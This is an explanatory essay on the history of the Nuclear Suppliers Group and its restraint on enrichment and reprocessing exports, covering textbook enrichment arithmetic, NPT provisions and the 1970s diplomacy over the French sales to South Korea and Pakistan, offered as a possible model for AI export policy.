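# The Nuclear Suppliers Group and restraint on enrichment and reprocessing transfers, as a model for AI

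## What are enrichment and reprocessing, and why are they treated as sensitive?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal body of 48 states that agree on common rules for nuclear exports. Since the 1970s its members have sold reactors and reactor fuel to much of the world. But they have mostly declined to sell enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and leftover uranium from spent reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant have civilian uses, and both can produce material for bombs. States that supply artificial intelligence may want to study the group's history because it is a fifty-year test of whether suppliers can share a technology widely while withholding its most dangerous part.

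### From ore to spent fuel

Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb. It is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in their number of neutrons: about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. The physicist John Holdren explains in his May 2026 essay *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Most power reactors need a higher proportion of it than natural uranium contains. Mined uranium is therefore converted into a form that can become a gas, then enriched, then made into fuel (World Nuclear News, *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth*, 2026). After some years in a reactor, the fuel is spent, and the operator either stores it or sends it for reprocessing.

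This chain can produce weapons-usable material at two points, the first of which is enrichment. Most reactors run on uranium with 3.5% to 5% uranium-235, some advanced designs need up to 20%, and weapon designers prefer more than 90%. The same technology can enrich uranium to any of these levels.

The second point, reprocessing, comes after the reactor. While the fuel is in use, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, includes a diagram that shows the same two routes to a bomb, uranium through enrichment and plutonium through reprocessing, plus the shortcut of buying or stealing the finished material.

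### Why a reactor is less dangerous than a fuel plant

Iran illustrates the difference between running a reactor on imported fuel and having enrichment plants, because it has had both. Its only power reactor, at Bushehr, is a Russian design, and Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back after use. The fresh fuel contains far too little uranium-235 for an explosive, and Iran could not enrich it further without an enrichment plant. Holdren puts the theoretical minimum for a bomb at about 20% uranium-235 and calls a bomb at that level hardly practical. If Russia stopped deliveries, the reactor would sit idle.

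Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had used its enrichment plants to build up 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. In June 2026, during the war that began that February, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked inspectorate in Vienna, told its board that inspectors had just been back to Bushehr for a routine visit. However, nobody from the agency had been able to check the 440 kilograms for almost a year (IAEA, 2026).

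About 1% of a power reactor's spent fuel is plutonium. On Holdren's figures, a large reactor takes in around 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year and discharges nearly the same weight, which would include about 200 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms are enough for a first-generation bomb, so a year's spent fuel contains enough for about 25. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, argues that because the percentage is so low, a country would need a very long time to collect enough for a bomb, but these quantities suggest otherwise. The plutonium is hard to obtain because it is mixed with fission products so radioactive that nobody can handle the fuel without heavy shielding, and only a reprocessing plant can separate it. Holdren notes that such a plant is more demanding and more dangerous than an enrichment plant, and harder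 to hide. A supplier that sells a reactor without a reprocessing plant therefore withholds the means of extracting the plutonium, and can reduce the risk further by taking back the spent fuel.

Fred McGoldrick, who negotiated nuclear agreements for the US State Department, set out the case against spreading the two technologies in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (2011). He argued that a state that already holds separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium can break its promises and have a weapon soon afterwards. He added that reprocessing plants are costly and difficult to inspect, that secret centrifuge plants are hard to find at all, and that terrorists would like to steal what either kind of plant produces. Owning such a plant may also strengthen officials who want a bomb, and may prompt nervous neighbours to build a standby capability of their own. For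 power reactors, by contrast, he saw little evidence that starting a nuclear energy programme makes a weapons programme more likely.

The political argument is the hardest of these to test, because a government already considering nuclear weapons has its own reasons to want an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The other arguments depend on physics and the practical limits of inspection, not on anyone's motives.

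Most countries can run reactors without their own enrichment or reprocessing plants, so withholding the plants usually does them little harm. Utilities can buy enrichment as a service from companies such as Urenco, which the British and Dutch governments own together with two German utilities. McGoldrick found that most states with nuclear power do not pursue either technology, and that a country with a handful of reactors has little economic reason to. Of those that did, some doubted that foreign suppliers would keep delivering, some wanted to stretch their uranium by recycling it, and some saw the plant as a sign of national achievement.

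### How much of the work is already in reactor fuel

Uranium at 4% looks a long way from uranium at 90%, as if the enricher had barely started. That impression is wrong, and a short calculation shows by how much. The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit (SWU). MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a classroom handout, gives the formula. Every batch of uranium gets a value per kilogram that depends only on x, its share of uranium-235:

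V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

An enrichment plant splits a quantity of feed, F, into a quantity of enriched product, P, and a depleted remainder, W, which engineers call the tails. The separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the total value of what went in:

S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

No uranium disappears on the way, so F = P(x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W), and W = F − P.

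Suppose the aim is 1 kilogram at 90%. The feed is natural uranium at 0.711%, the tails keep 0.3%, and there are no losses. The balance equation then calls for 218.2 kilograms of feed, of which 217.2 end up as tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its quantity gives

S = 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU.

Making the same kilogram of uranium at 90%, again with 0.3% tails, requires 24.2 kilograms at 4%, roughly the level of reactor fuel. Producing that 4% material from natural uranium takes 5.28 SWU per kilogram, or 128 SWU in total, which is 66% of the 193 SWU needed to reach 90%. Starting from 20% material instead requires only 4.6 kilograms, at 38.3 SWU each, so 174 SWU, or 90% of the total work, has been done by the time the uranium reaches 20%.

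| Share of uranium-235 | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | SWU done so far | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 24.2 | 128 | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 90% | 1 | 193 | 100% |

The result arises because enrichment removes uranium-238 and, as the second column shows, removes most of it early. By the time the product reaches 4%, the plant has discarded 194 of the 217 kilograms it will discard in total, so the remaining enrichment involves only a small amount of material.

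The choice of tails hardly matters, since at 0.2% the two shares become 68% and 91%. Holdren calculates that enriching to 5% takes 71% of the separative work needed to reach 93%. These figures don't show how long it would take to make a weapon. Separative work tracks the energy and equipment that a task needs, as the MIT handout explains, but a government would also have to adapt its plant and then build the weapon. Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for building the weapon alone.

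The problem is worse because a bomb needs much less enrichment than a power reactor. A large reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, while the uranium for one simple bomb needs 5,000 to 10,000, depending on the design. Iran's total enrichment capacity before the 2025 strikes was 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, by the estimates Holdren uses. That was too little to fuel the Bushehr reactor, but even the lower figure was enough, in theory, for six to twelve bombs a year. A plant that is far too small to make sense as a fuel business can therefore still be large enough to alarm neighbouring countries, and any plant that can fuel even one large reactor is also large enough to produce uranium for weapons.

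### What the treaty permits and what inspectors check

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the legal background to enrichment and reprocessing transfers. Most of the world's states belong to it as non-nuclear-weapon states, which means they have given up the right to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Two of its provisions matter most to suppliers, and both appear in full in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

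Under Article III.2, each party undertakes not to provide "source or special fissionable material" (roughly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless that material is under safeguards. The same rule applies to equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material, the kind that can fuel a chain reaction. For equipment, the safeguards must cover the fissionable material that passes through it.

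Under Article IV, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, as long as they keep their promises about weapons. They also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses, with particular regard to developing countries.

The words enrichment and reprocessing do not appear anywhere in the treaty, and suppliers and developing states have long argued over whether the right in Article IV covers them. Article X also lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. McGoldrick concluded that a state could build enrichment and reprocessing plants while a member, stockpile weapons-usable material under inspection, then give notice and leave without, strictly speaking, violating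 anything.

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. At first they covered only particular items, such as one imported reactor and its fuel. Since 1971, the standard agreement has covered all the nuclear material in a country, whether imported or produced domestically (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, *Non-proliferation, nuclear technology and peaceful uses*, 2025). These are known as comprehensive or full-scope safeguards. The government declares what material it has and where, and inspectors compare the records with the material itself. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. In 2025, the agency made nearly 3,000 checks in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience,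 shared responsibility* (2026).

Inspections cannot physically stop a government from taking the material, but they make it more likely that other states will find out in time to act. A government that diverts spent fuel from a reactor must still reprocess it before using it in a weapon. Separated plutonium diverted from a fuel plant has already been through that step, so even a prompt warning gives other states less time to act.

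A second weakness of ordinary safeguards is that they start from what a government has declared. A state that signs the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, addresses this by giving the IAEA more information and letting inspectors into more places. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024), the main additions are short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site and "complementary" access, which inspectors can use to make sure that no undeclared material is present or to resolve inconsistencies in what the state has told them. A Protocol gives the IAEA a basis for judging whether a state has undeclared material, whereas without one it can vouch only for the material the state has declared.

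Adopting an Additional Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. Saudi Arabia's planned nuclear deal with the United States would not include one, but the IAEA's chief still called the deal's inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*).

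### The first trigger list

Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 without a definition of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. An exporter that read the phrase strictly would lose orders to one that read it loosely. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states, some of them not yet parties to the treaty, met informally in Vienna to agree on one reading. The group became known as the Zangger Committee after its chair, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. Its aims, as the Zangger Committee (2026) still describes them, were a shared definition and shared conditions of supply "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Commerce was part of the purpose from the beginning, since a supplier could require safeguards without losing orders if its competitors required them too.

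The members wrote their understandings into two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. The committee says they had agreed on the substance in 1972. An older committee history, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in *Export Controls* (2026), dates the memoranda to 14 August 1974, and the IAEA published them on 3 September. Reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment equipment all went on what became known as the "trigger list", because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards.

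A buyer outside the NPT had to meet three conditions. It could not divert the material to nuclear explosives, it had to accept IAEA safeguards, and it could pass the goods on to another state outside the treaty only if that state also accepted safeguards. The committee cannot enforce these conditions. Its members decided at the outset that their decisions would not be legally binding, and each declared that it would apply the understandings through its own export laws. The arrangement has still lasted, and the committee now has 39 members. They have kept adding detail to the list as the technology changed, including on gas centrifuges in 1984 and several other enrichment methods in 1994. They last amended it in November 2025.

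The Zangger Committee did not rank the items on its list by danger. Under its 1974 memoranda, a supplier could sell a reprocessing plant to a country that had never joined the NPT on the same terms as a reactor, and that country could go on running other nuclear facilities without inspection. In slides prepared for an NPT conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) dates its own start to 1975, after "a nuclear explosion", which was India's test of May 1974. It also notes that the Zangger list covers material and equipment, while its own controls also cover technology, including the know-how for building a plant.

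## How did the Nuclear Suppliers Group come about?

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. American heavy water slowed the reactor's neutrons well enough for it to run on natural uranium. India had never joined the NPT, and CIRUS was not subject to safeguards inspections. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a study of British archives, notes that this was partly because Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed.

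A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The minister asked him how anyone could stop the technology spreading, and what to tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy. Kissinger apparently had no answer. The record of their talk is in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of US government papers with commentary.

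India's 1974 nuclear test exposed a gap in the conditions of supply, because a buyer that had promised peaceful use could call a nuclear explosion peaceful. The Zangger Committee, then finishing its trigger list, could not close the gap alone. Its list left out know-how, and France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT, took no part in the committee.

In March 1974, two months before India's nuclear test, the US National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee, in its *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), proposed talks with other suppliers about limits on enrichment and reprocessing exports. The committee also expected equal terms to protect American firms from losing sales to less careful competitors. The test led Kissinger, who had been dismissive of the NPT, to take up the idea.

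### Getting France to London

At a staff meeting on 2 August 1974, Kissinger chose to hold a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters instead of a large public conference, the other option his advisers had offered. He thought the spread of nuclear weapons would threaten dozens of other countries before it threatened the United States, and he did not want his government to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" on their behalf, so other suppliers would have to share the work.

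The American invitation that autumn proposed five points. Suppliers would sell only under peaceful-use agreements, require IAEA safeguards on what they sold, insist on protection against theft, and consider stringent conditions for regions at risk of conflict. They would also exercise "special restraint" over weapons-grade material and enrichment and reprocessing technology, so even the opening American proposal stopped short of a ban.

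By December, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had accepted. West Germany would attend if all the key suppliers did, including France, and Japan had not replied. Kissinger's advisers thought France had its own reasons to cooperate, since more nuclear-armed states would erode its status and more enrichment plants would compete with the ones it was building. But French officials worried about how attending would look. They did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves or end up alone at a conference table while everyone else pressed them to change policy.

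Presidents Gerald Ford and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing discussed the matter on Martinique that month. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Giscard was wary of another CoCom, the committee through which Western allies controlled exports to communist countries. He complained that a sale of electronics to Poland had once taken three years to clear. Kissinger assured him that the suppliers would agree only on safeguards and then "let each country make its own sales decision". Giscard asked whether the flow of nuclear materials could be limited at all, and Kissinger answered, "I think we can slow it down."

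*Page 16 from FCO 66751* (2023), a British summary of the Franco-American talks in early 1975, describes the French as content with the first two American points but still opposed to any general non-proliferation commitment and to safeguards on a buyer's whole fuel cycle. In private, the French told the Americans that they would voluntarily require buyers to put any future reprocessing plant under safeguards, whoever helped to build it. The Americans were relieved and kept the news from other governments to avoid offending Paris, but it leaked, and a British official recorded the leak (*Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023)).

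In April 1975 Kissinger assured the French foreign minister in writing that the suppliers would decide by consensus, that their decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that the meetings would be informal and confidential. French officials had already said that the outcome would be the "least common denominator". George Vest, the State Department official in charge of the talks, replied that this was "the nature of such activities".

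### The bargaining of 1975 to 1977

The seven governments first met in London on 23 April 1975 (the National Security Archive gives 25 April). *Pages 39-40 from FCO 66751* (2023) records that the United States had suggested Paris and the French proposed London instead. Elliott and Lodal, in *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* (1975), told Kissinger that the participants broadly agreed on most of the conditions: no use in explosives, safeguards on the exported items, physical security, and the same terms for any resale. They split over enrichment and reprocessing. The French would not make such exports depend on safeguards across the buyer's entire fuel cycle, and West Germany generally sided with them. The other governments, whatever their own views, would not accept stricter conditions than the French did, because their customers would then have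 gone to France.

Washington then drafted a paper on the strictest terms it thought France could accept. Under these terms, any exported enrichment or reprocessing plant would have multinational owners, and the supplier would help run it. This met resistance too. By September, Elliott and Lodal were advising Kissinger on whether to back out of the compromises and demand more, including full-scope safeguards and a ban on selling the two technologies to sensitive regions. They thought most other suppliers would support at least some of this, and that the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany. But they advised against demanding more because American nuclear exports gave Washington little leverage over either country, Kissinger had promised not to isolate the French, and the talks might collapse.

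They acknowledged that the agreement within reach would permit West Germany's sale of sensitive technology to Brazil and the French reprocessing deals with South Korea and Pakistan, even though the public had come to expect the suppliers to stop such sales. Kissinger approved the softer approach.

Canada pressed hardest for full-scope safeguards at the September meeting. France, which had itself refused to join the NPT, objected that this was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on buyers. It proposed instead that safeguards cover whatever an exported plant produced, and called this "the practical equivalent" of the Canadian proposal. The two were not quite equivalent, because the French version would still let a country run a plant it had built itself, on uranium it had mined itself, without inspection. Before the meeting, British officials had counted four of the seven suppliers in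 favour of full-scope safeguards and two more who would agree if France did. Because the group decided by consensus, France could block the condition alone.

The suppliers finished their guidelines in November 1975. Supplier involvement in exported plants had become optional, and France conceded only that the group might reconsider full-scope safeguards. Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements and put France and West Germany on record as restricting access to sensitive technology. He added that they could not prevent a country from developing its own.

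Suppliers divided differently over sensitive sales than over safeguards. Vest (1976) reported in *George Vest to the Secretary of State, 'London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting'* that in June 1976 the Americans lobbied for a "long term and stable regime of restraint" on enrichment and reprocessing exports, in effect a moratorium. The French supported it, but the West Germans were uneasy, partly because of Brazil. British officials claimed to have persuaded the Ford administration to call for restraint instead of an outright moratorium.

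In November Britain again proposed full-scope safeguards, and most delegations supported them. According to *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy*, France had been the only opponent at the previous meeting. When President Jimmy Carter's administration took up the proposal in 1977, West Germany was also opposed and France talked of leaving the group.

### What the 1978 guidelines required

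The members agreed in September 1977 to publish their guidelines. Press leaks had fed talk in the developing world of a "secret cartel", and exporters needed to know the rules they were supposed to follow. Fifteen governments sent the text to the IAEA in January 1978, and the agency circulated it a month later as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). The guidelines are parallel national policies, not a treaty. Each government wrote that it had decided to act in accordance with them.

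Paragraph 1 of the guidelines applies them to exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it belongs to the NPT. France had insisted on that, and the nuclear-weapon states had an interest in leaving themselves out. Under paragraph 2, a supplier should sell trigger-list items only after the buyer's government has formally ruled out any use that would result in "any nuclear explosive device", which removes India's argument about peaceful explosions. Under paragraph 3, the supplier and recipient should agree on levels of protection against theft, with the highest level applying to two kilograms or more of plutonium, or five kilograms or more of uranium enriched to at least 20%.

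Paragraph 4 requires IAEA safeguards as a condition of supply, but only on the items transferred. In paragraph 5, the suppliers promise to reconsider their safeguards requirements together "whenever appropriate", which is all that remained of the campaign for full-scope safeguards.

Paragraph 6 of the guidelines extends safeguards to copies of imported plants. If a country imports an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the know-how for one, it must accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it builds during an agreed period of at least 20 years. If it buys a centrifuge plant and opens another ten years later, the second plant is subject to inspection even if the country says its own engineers designed it. Under the guidelines, every such plant counts as a copy, and the country cannot dispute this.

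The policy of withholding rested on a sentence in paragraph 7 of the guidelines, under which suppliers "should exercise restraint" when they transfer sensitive plants, the technology behind them or material usable in weapons. The guidelines do not define restraint, set a test for sales, name types of buyer to refuse, or require a government to explain its decisions to the others. The next sentence begins "If enrichment or reprocessing facilities, equipment or technology are to be transferred", so the drafters plainly expected some sales. In that case suppliers "should encourage" the buyer to accept supplier involvement or multinational participation instead of a purely national plant. If the buyer declined, the sale could still go ahead. A government that sold a reprocessing plant under safeguards might face complaints from its partners, but they would find it hard to show that it had broken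 the guidelines.

The guidelines set firmer limits on a plant once it is sold. Under paragraph 8, the buyer should agree not to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent, either in the imported plant or in one based on its technology. Most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade is already done by that level, however. Under paragraph 9, suppliers should seek a say over how the buyer reprocesses, stores or passes on weapons-usable material, but only where "appropriate and practicable". Paragraph 10 extends the original conditions to resales and requires the first supplier's consent before a buyer passes on sensitive technology.

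Paragraphs 11 to 13 cover cooperation on physical security, support for the IAEA and plant designs that make inspection easier. Under paragraph 14, suppliers should consult one another about sensitive cases and suspected violations, and could agree to cut off nuclear trade with an offender. Under paragraph 15, they should be prudent about risks the other clauses don't cover. Paragraph 16 requires unanimous consent for any change, so a single government could keep full-scope safeguards out of the guidelines indefinitely.

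The covering letters show uneven commitment. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote that they did not yet have the laws to control technology transfers fully. Czechoslovakia and Poland went further than the text and announced that they would supply only countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The Soviet Union promised to keep arguing for that rule.

### Thirteen years without a meeting

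The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. France argued that its work was complete and that another meeting would make developing countries suspect the suppliers of ganging up on them. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting. But the Carter administration cared most about reprocessing and had moved the debate over it to a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, its senior non-proliferation official, told Stewart decades later that this had kicked full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

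Meanwhile, the group had not controlled a large category of dual-use goods, which have industrial uses but can also serve a weapons programme. British officials called them "grey area" items. Pakistan was buying them for its centrifuges. As early as 1976, Britain had signs that Pakistan was seeking inverters, which control the frequency of an electricity supply and are also used in lifts and other machines. There was no meeting at which to raise the matter, so British diplomats approached other manufacturing countries one at a time in 1978. A proposal to control centrifuge components went to the Zangger Committee in 1981, but the committee's narrower mandate limited the result.

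Stewart argues that the group would probably have become a key forum for controlling such goods if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, but his own documents give a reason to doubt it. British officials were reluctant to discuss Pakistan with the Soviet Union, which had a seat in the group, because they feared pushing Pakistan towards Moscow.

### Iraq and the Warsaw decisions

Iraq ran a secret weapons programme even though it had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. It bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make equipment that was on the trigger list. The list covered specially designed nuclear equipment, such as finished centrifuge parts, but not the machine tools that could make them.

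The discovery of Iraq's programme, which many accounts credit with reviving the group, was probably the main reason for quick agreement, but not the only one. In 1990 a committee of the NPT's review conference had already called for better coordination of exports outside the treaty's definition and for full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. The group met in The Hague on 5 to 7 March 1991, within days of the end of the Gulf War and before UN inspectors had gone into Iraq. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, denied that anyone had suddenly discovered the problem and thought the war had supplied the political support for an early agreement.

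The working group met four times in nine months, and the members adopted its proposals in Warsaw in April 1992. According to the group's official history, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the members added a second set of guidelines, with its own list, for dual-use goods that could contribute significantly to a bomb or to nuclear activities outside safeguards. Members would notify one another when they refused such an export, and would consult the member that had refused it before approving it themselves.

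They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new trigger-list exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, with exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. Canada had failed to get this condition adopted in 1975, but it now passed fairly easily. The United States and Germany already required it for their own exports, and France was ready to accept it by March 1991. France then joined the NPT in August 1992, so it no longer had to defend buyers' freedom to stay outside a treaty it had itself rejected. The new rule covered much more than enrichment and reprocessing. A country that kept even one nuclear facility closed to inspectors could no longer buy an ordinary power reactor from a member unless the group made an exception, as it did for India in 2008.

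The members could not agree on stronger rules for enrichment and reprocessing transfers. The revised guidelines of the early 1990s, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, repeat the sentence about restraint word for word, and it remained in force until 2011.

### From seven governments to 48

The founders had kept the group small so that it could reach agreement. When they began to enlarge it in 1976, they looked for actual or potential suppliers that would accept its aims, and brought in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland. Switzerland had also joined by the time of publication, bringing the membership to fifteen. They did not invite Australia, a possible uranium exporter, because doing so would have made it hard to refuse South Africa, Niger and Gabon. They also discussed admitting customer countries, possibly including India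 and Pakistan, but did not reach a decision.

Governments kept signing up to the guidelines even while the group held no meetings. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* list shows that Australia joined in 1978, Finland in 1980, and Bulgaria, Denmark, Greece, Ireland and Luxembourg in 1984. Russia, which took over the Soviet seat, counts as a founder. Several countries that suppliers had once worried about joined after the group's revival: Argentina in 1994, South Africa and South Korea in 1995, and Brazil in 1996. Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* noted at the time that China, admitted in May 2004, was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT to join. Serbia was the most recent to join, in 2013.

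A country that wants to join today should be able to supply listed items, even if only by letting them pass through its territory. It should also have export-control laws and belong to the NPT or an equivalent treaty. Most of the 48 members lack a complete fuel cycle and import much of their nuclear equipment, so the group is no longer a club of sellers. It still decides by consensus, as Kissinger promised the French in 1975, so any member can block a change to the rules.

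## How were the French reprocessing sales to South Korea and Pakistan stopped?

While the suppliers bargained in London, France was selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Kissinger had promised the French that the group's decisions would not affect contracts already signed, so the United States had to stop both sales by other means. South Korea gave up its plant in January 1976, within six months of the first direct American demand. France did not withdraw from the Pakistani contract until 1978, when Pakistan was already building a centrifuge plant with technology it had never sought from France.

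### Two plants from one company

The seller in both cases was Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN), an engineering company that worked with France's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). On 18 October 1974, Pakistan signed a contract with SGN to design and build a plant at Chashma, in Punjab. A day later, South Korea and France exchanged a memorandum in Paris under which the CEA would supply technology and facilities for making and reprocessing reactor fuel. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) found that Seoul regarded the memorandum as equivalent to a treaty, although it was not binding. A contract with SGN followed on 12 April 1975. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of US government papers, dates the Korean deal to before India's test of May 1974. That looks too early, because a French official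 told the Americans late in 1974 that the talks with Seoul had only just begun.

In January 1972 South Korea approached two American companies and Mitsubishi Oil of Japan about reprocessing. American opposition ended those talks, so South Korea turned to France. Its president, Park Chung-hee, doubted that American protection would last. In 1970 Richard Nixon's administration had decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country, and soon afterwards Park started a secret weapons programme, Project 890. Pakistan feared India, which had defeated it in 1971 and had now set off a nuclear explosion.

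Both buyers agreed to IAEA safeguards on the French plants. The agency's board approved the Korean arrangement in September 1975, and the Pakistani agreement followed in March 1976. South Korea had also ratified the NPT in April 1975, which Pakistan never did, so the Korean sale met a stricter standard than the suppliers could then agree on. Washington still opposed it. When a Korean official offered to open the plant to American inspectors as well, Myron Kratzer of the State Department replied that he objected to having a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea at all, and that the quality of the safeguards was not the main concern.

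### Seoul gives way

The US had fairly good evidence of Park's intentions. In July 1974 its embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons eventually. That November, Kissinger's staff sent him a report that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. The report put the earliest possible date at 1980. Two months later, an intelligence study concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

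The United States first claimed that its nuclear agreement with South Korea gave it a veto over reprocessing any fuel used in American-supplied reactors, and South Korea accepted this reading in the summer of 1975. The French plant would then have needed spent fuel from another source, most obviously the CANDU heavy-water power reactor that Canada was negotiating to sell South Korea. State Department officials thought it was easier to divert plutonium-bearing fuel from a CANDU than from the more common American type of reactor.

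Canada had supplied the reactor behind India's nuclear test and did not want a repeat. At Washington's request, it dropped talks on selling South Korea a similar research reactor. It then made NPT ratification a condition of the CANDU sale and insisted on a say over reprocessing of the fuel. In July 1975 the Canadian ambassador told his American colleague that the CANDU sale could fall through if Seoul did not properly explain the French plant (*U.S. Embassy Seoul telegram 5016*).

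South Korea also risked losing a loan it wanted from the US Export-Import Bank for Kori II, its second American-built power reactor. Congressman Rees and Senator Stevenson had already agreed to postpone hearings on the loan (State Department). In a July 1975 memorandum, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott described a draft instruction to the embassy to warn Seoul that the reprocessing plant could jeopardize the loan. They doubted that the warning would settle the matter, because South Korea would still want nuclear guarantees that the United States could not give it for the long term.

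The ambassador, Richard Sneider, delivered the warning that summer. In September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, refused to cancel. He said that the plant was for study and research, that backing out would ruin Korea's credibility with France, and that Japan was doing the same thing without yet having ratified the NPT. Japan was buying a much larger French plant without American objection, and Sneider reported that the Koreans resented this. The United States answered that Japan had planned its plant years earlier, had a far bigger nuclear industry and did not border North Korea. Those differences were real, but relying on them meant judging buyers by their circumstances, a test the London guidelines did not include.

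In October, South Korea's ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter for weapons. State Department officials replied that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating", but his government refused again.

Kissinger approved a stronger campaign on 2 December 1975. Under the plan in Lord and Miller's *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing* (1975), Sneider would go to the prime minister and, if that failed, to Park, while Canada made a parallel approach and Washington kept France informed. Philip Habib, the assistant secretary of state for the region, pressed Park's chief aide in person (US Embassy Seoul, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, 1975). At a meeting in Japan from 10 to 12 December,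 the Koreans' supplier, SGN, told a Korean nuclear official that Giscard was withholding approval because he doubted that the plant was purely peaceful.

By 14 January the deputy prime minister had told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards cancelling, and asked for more time. Sneider refused. An American delegation was due on 22 January, and he said there would be no further talks until Seoul had decided. The Korean minister was more worried about the 26 January deadline for signing the CANDU agreement (State Department (1976)). South Korea gave up the French plant that month. Korean records describe the import as postponed indefinitely, and Canada signed on the 26th (The Korea Times (2008)).

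South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976, eleven months after the French talks ended, according to a 1978 CIA study examined in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Kissinger had therefore been premature in agreeing with Canada's foreign minister that they had delivered a "knockout blow" (History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*). Cancelling the plant removed the most likely source of plutonium, but Park still had his reasons for wanting a bomb.

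### Paris and Islamabad hold out

In March 1976 Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, about the sale to Pakistan. Sauvagnargues answered on 16 March that the sale was in keeping with the principles agreed in London and that he saw "no reasons not to sign" (State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976)). Two days later France, Pakistan and the IAEA concluded the safeguards agreement for Chashma.

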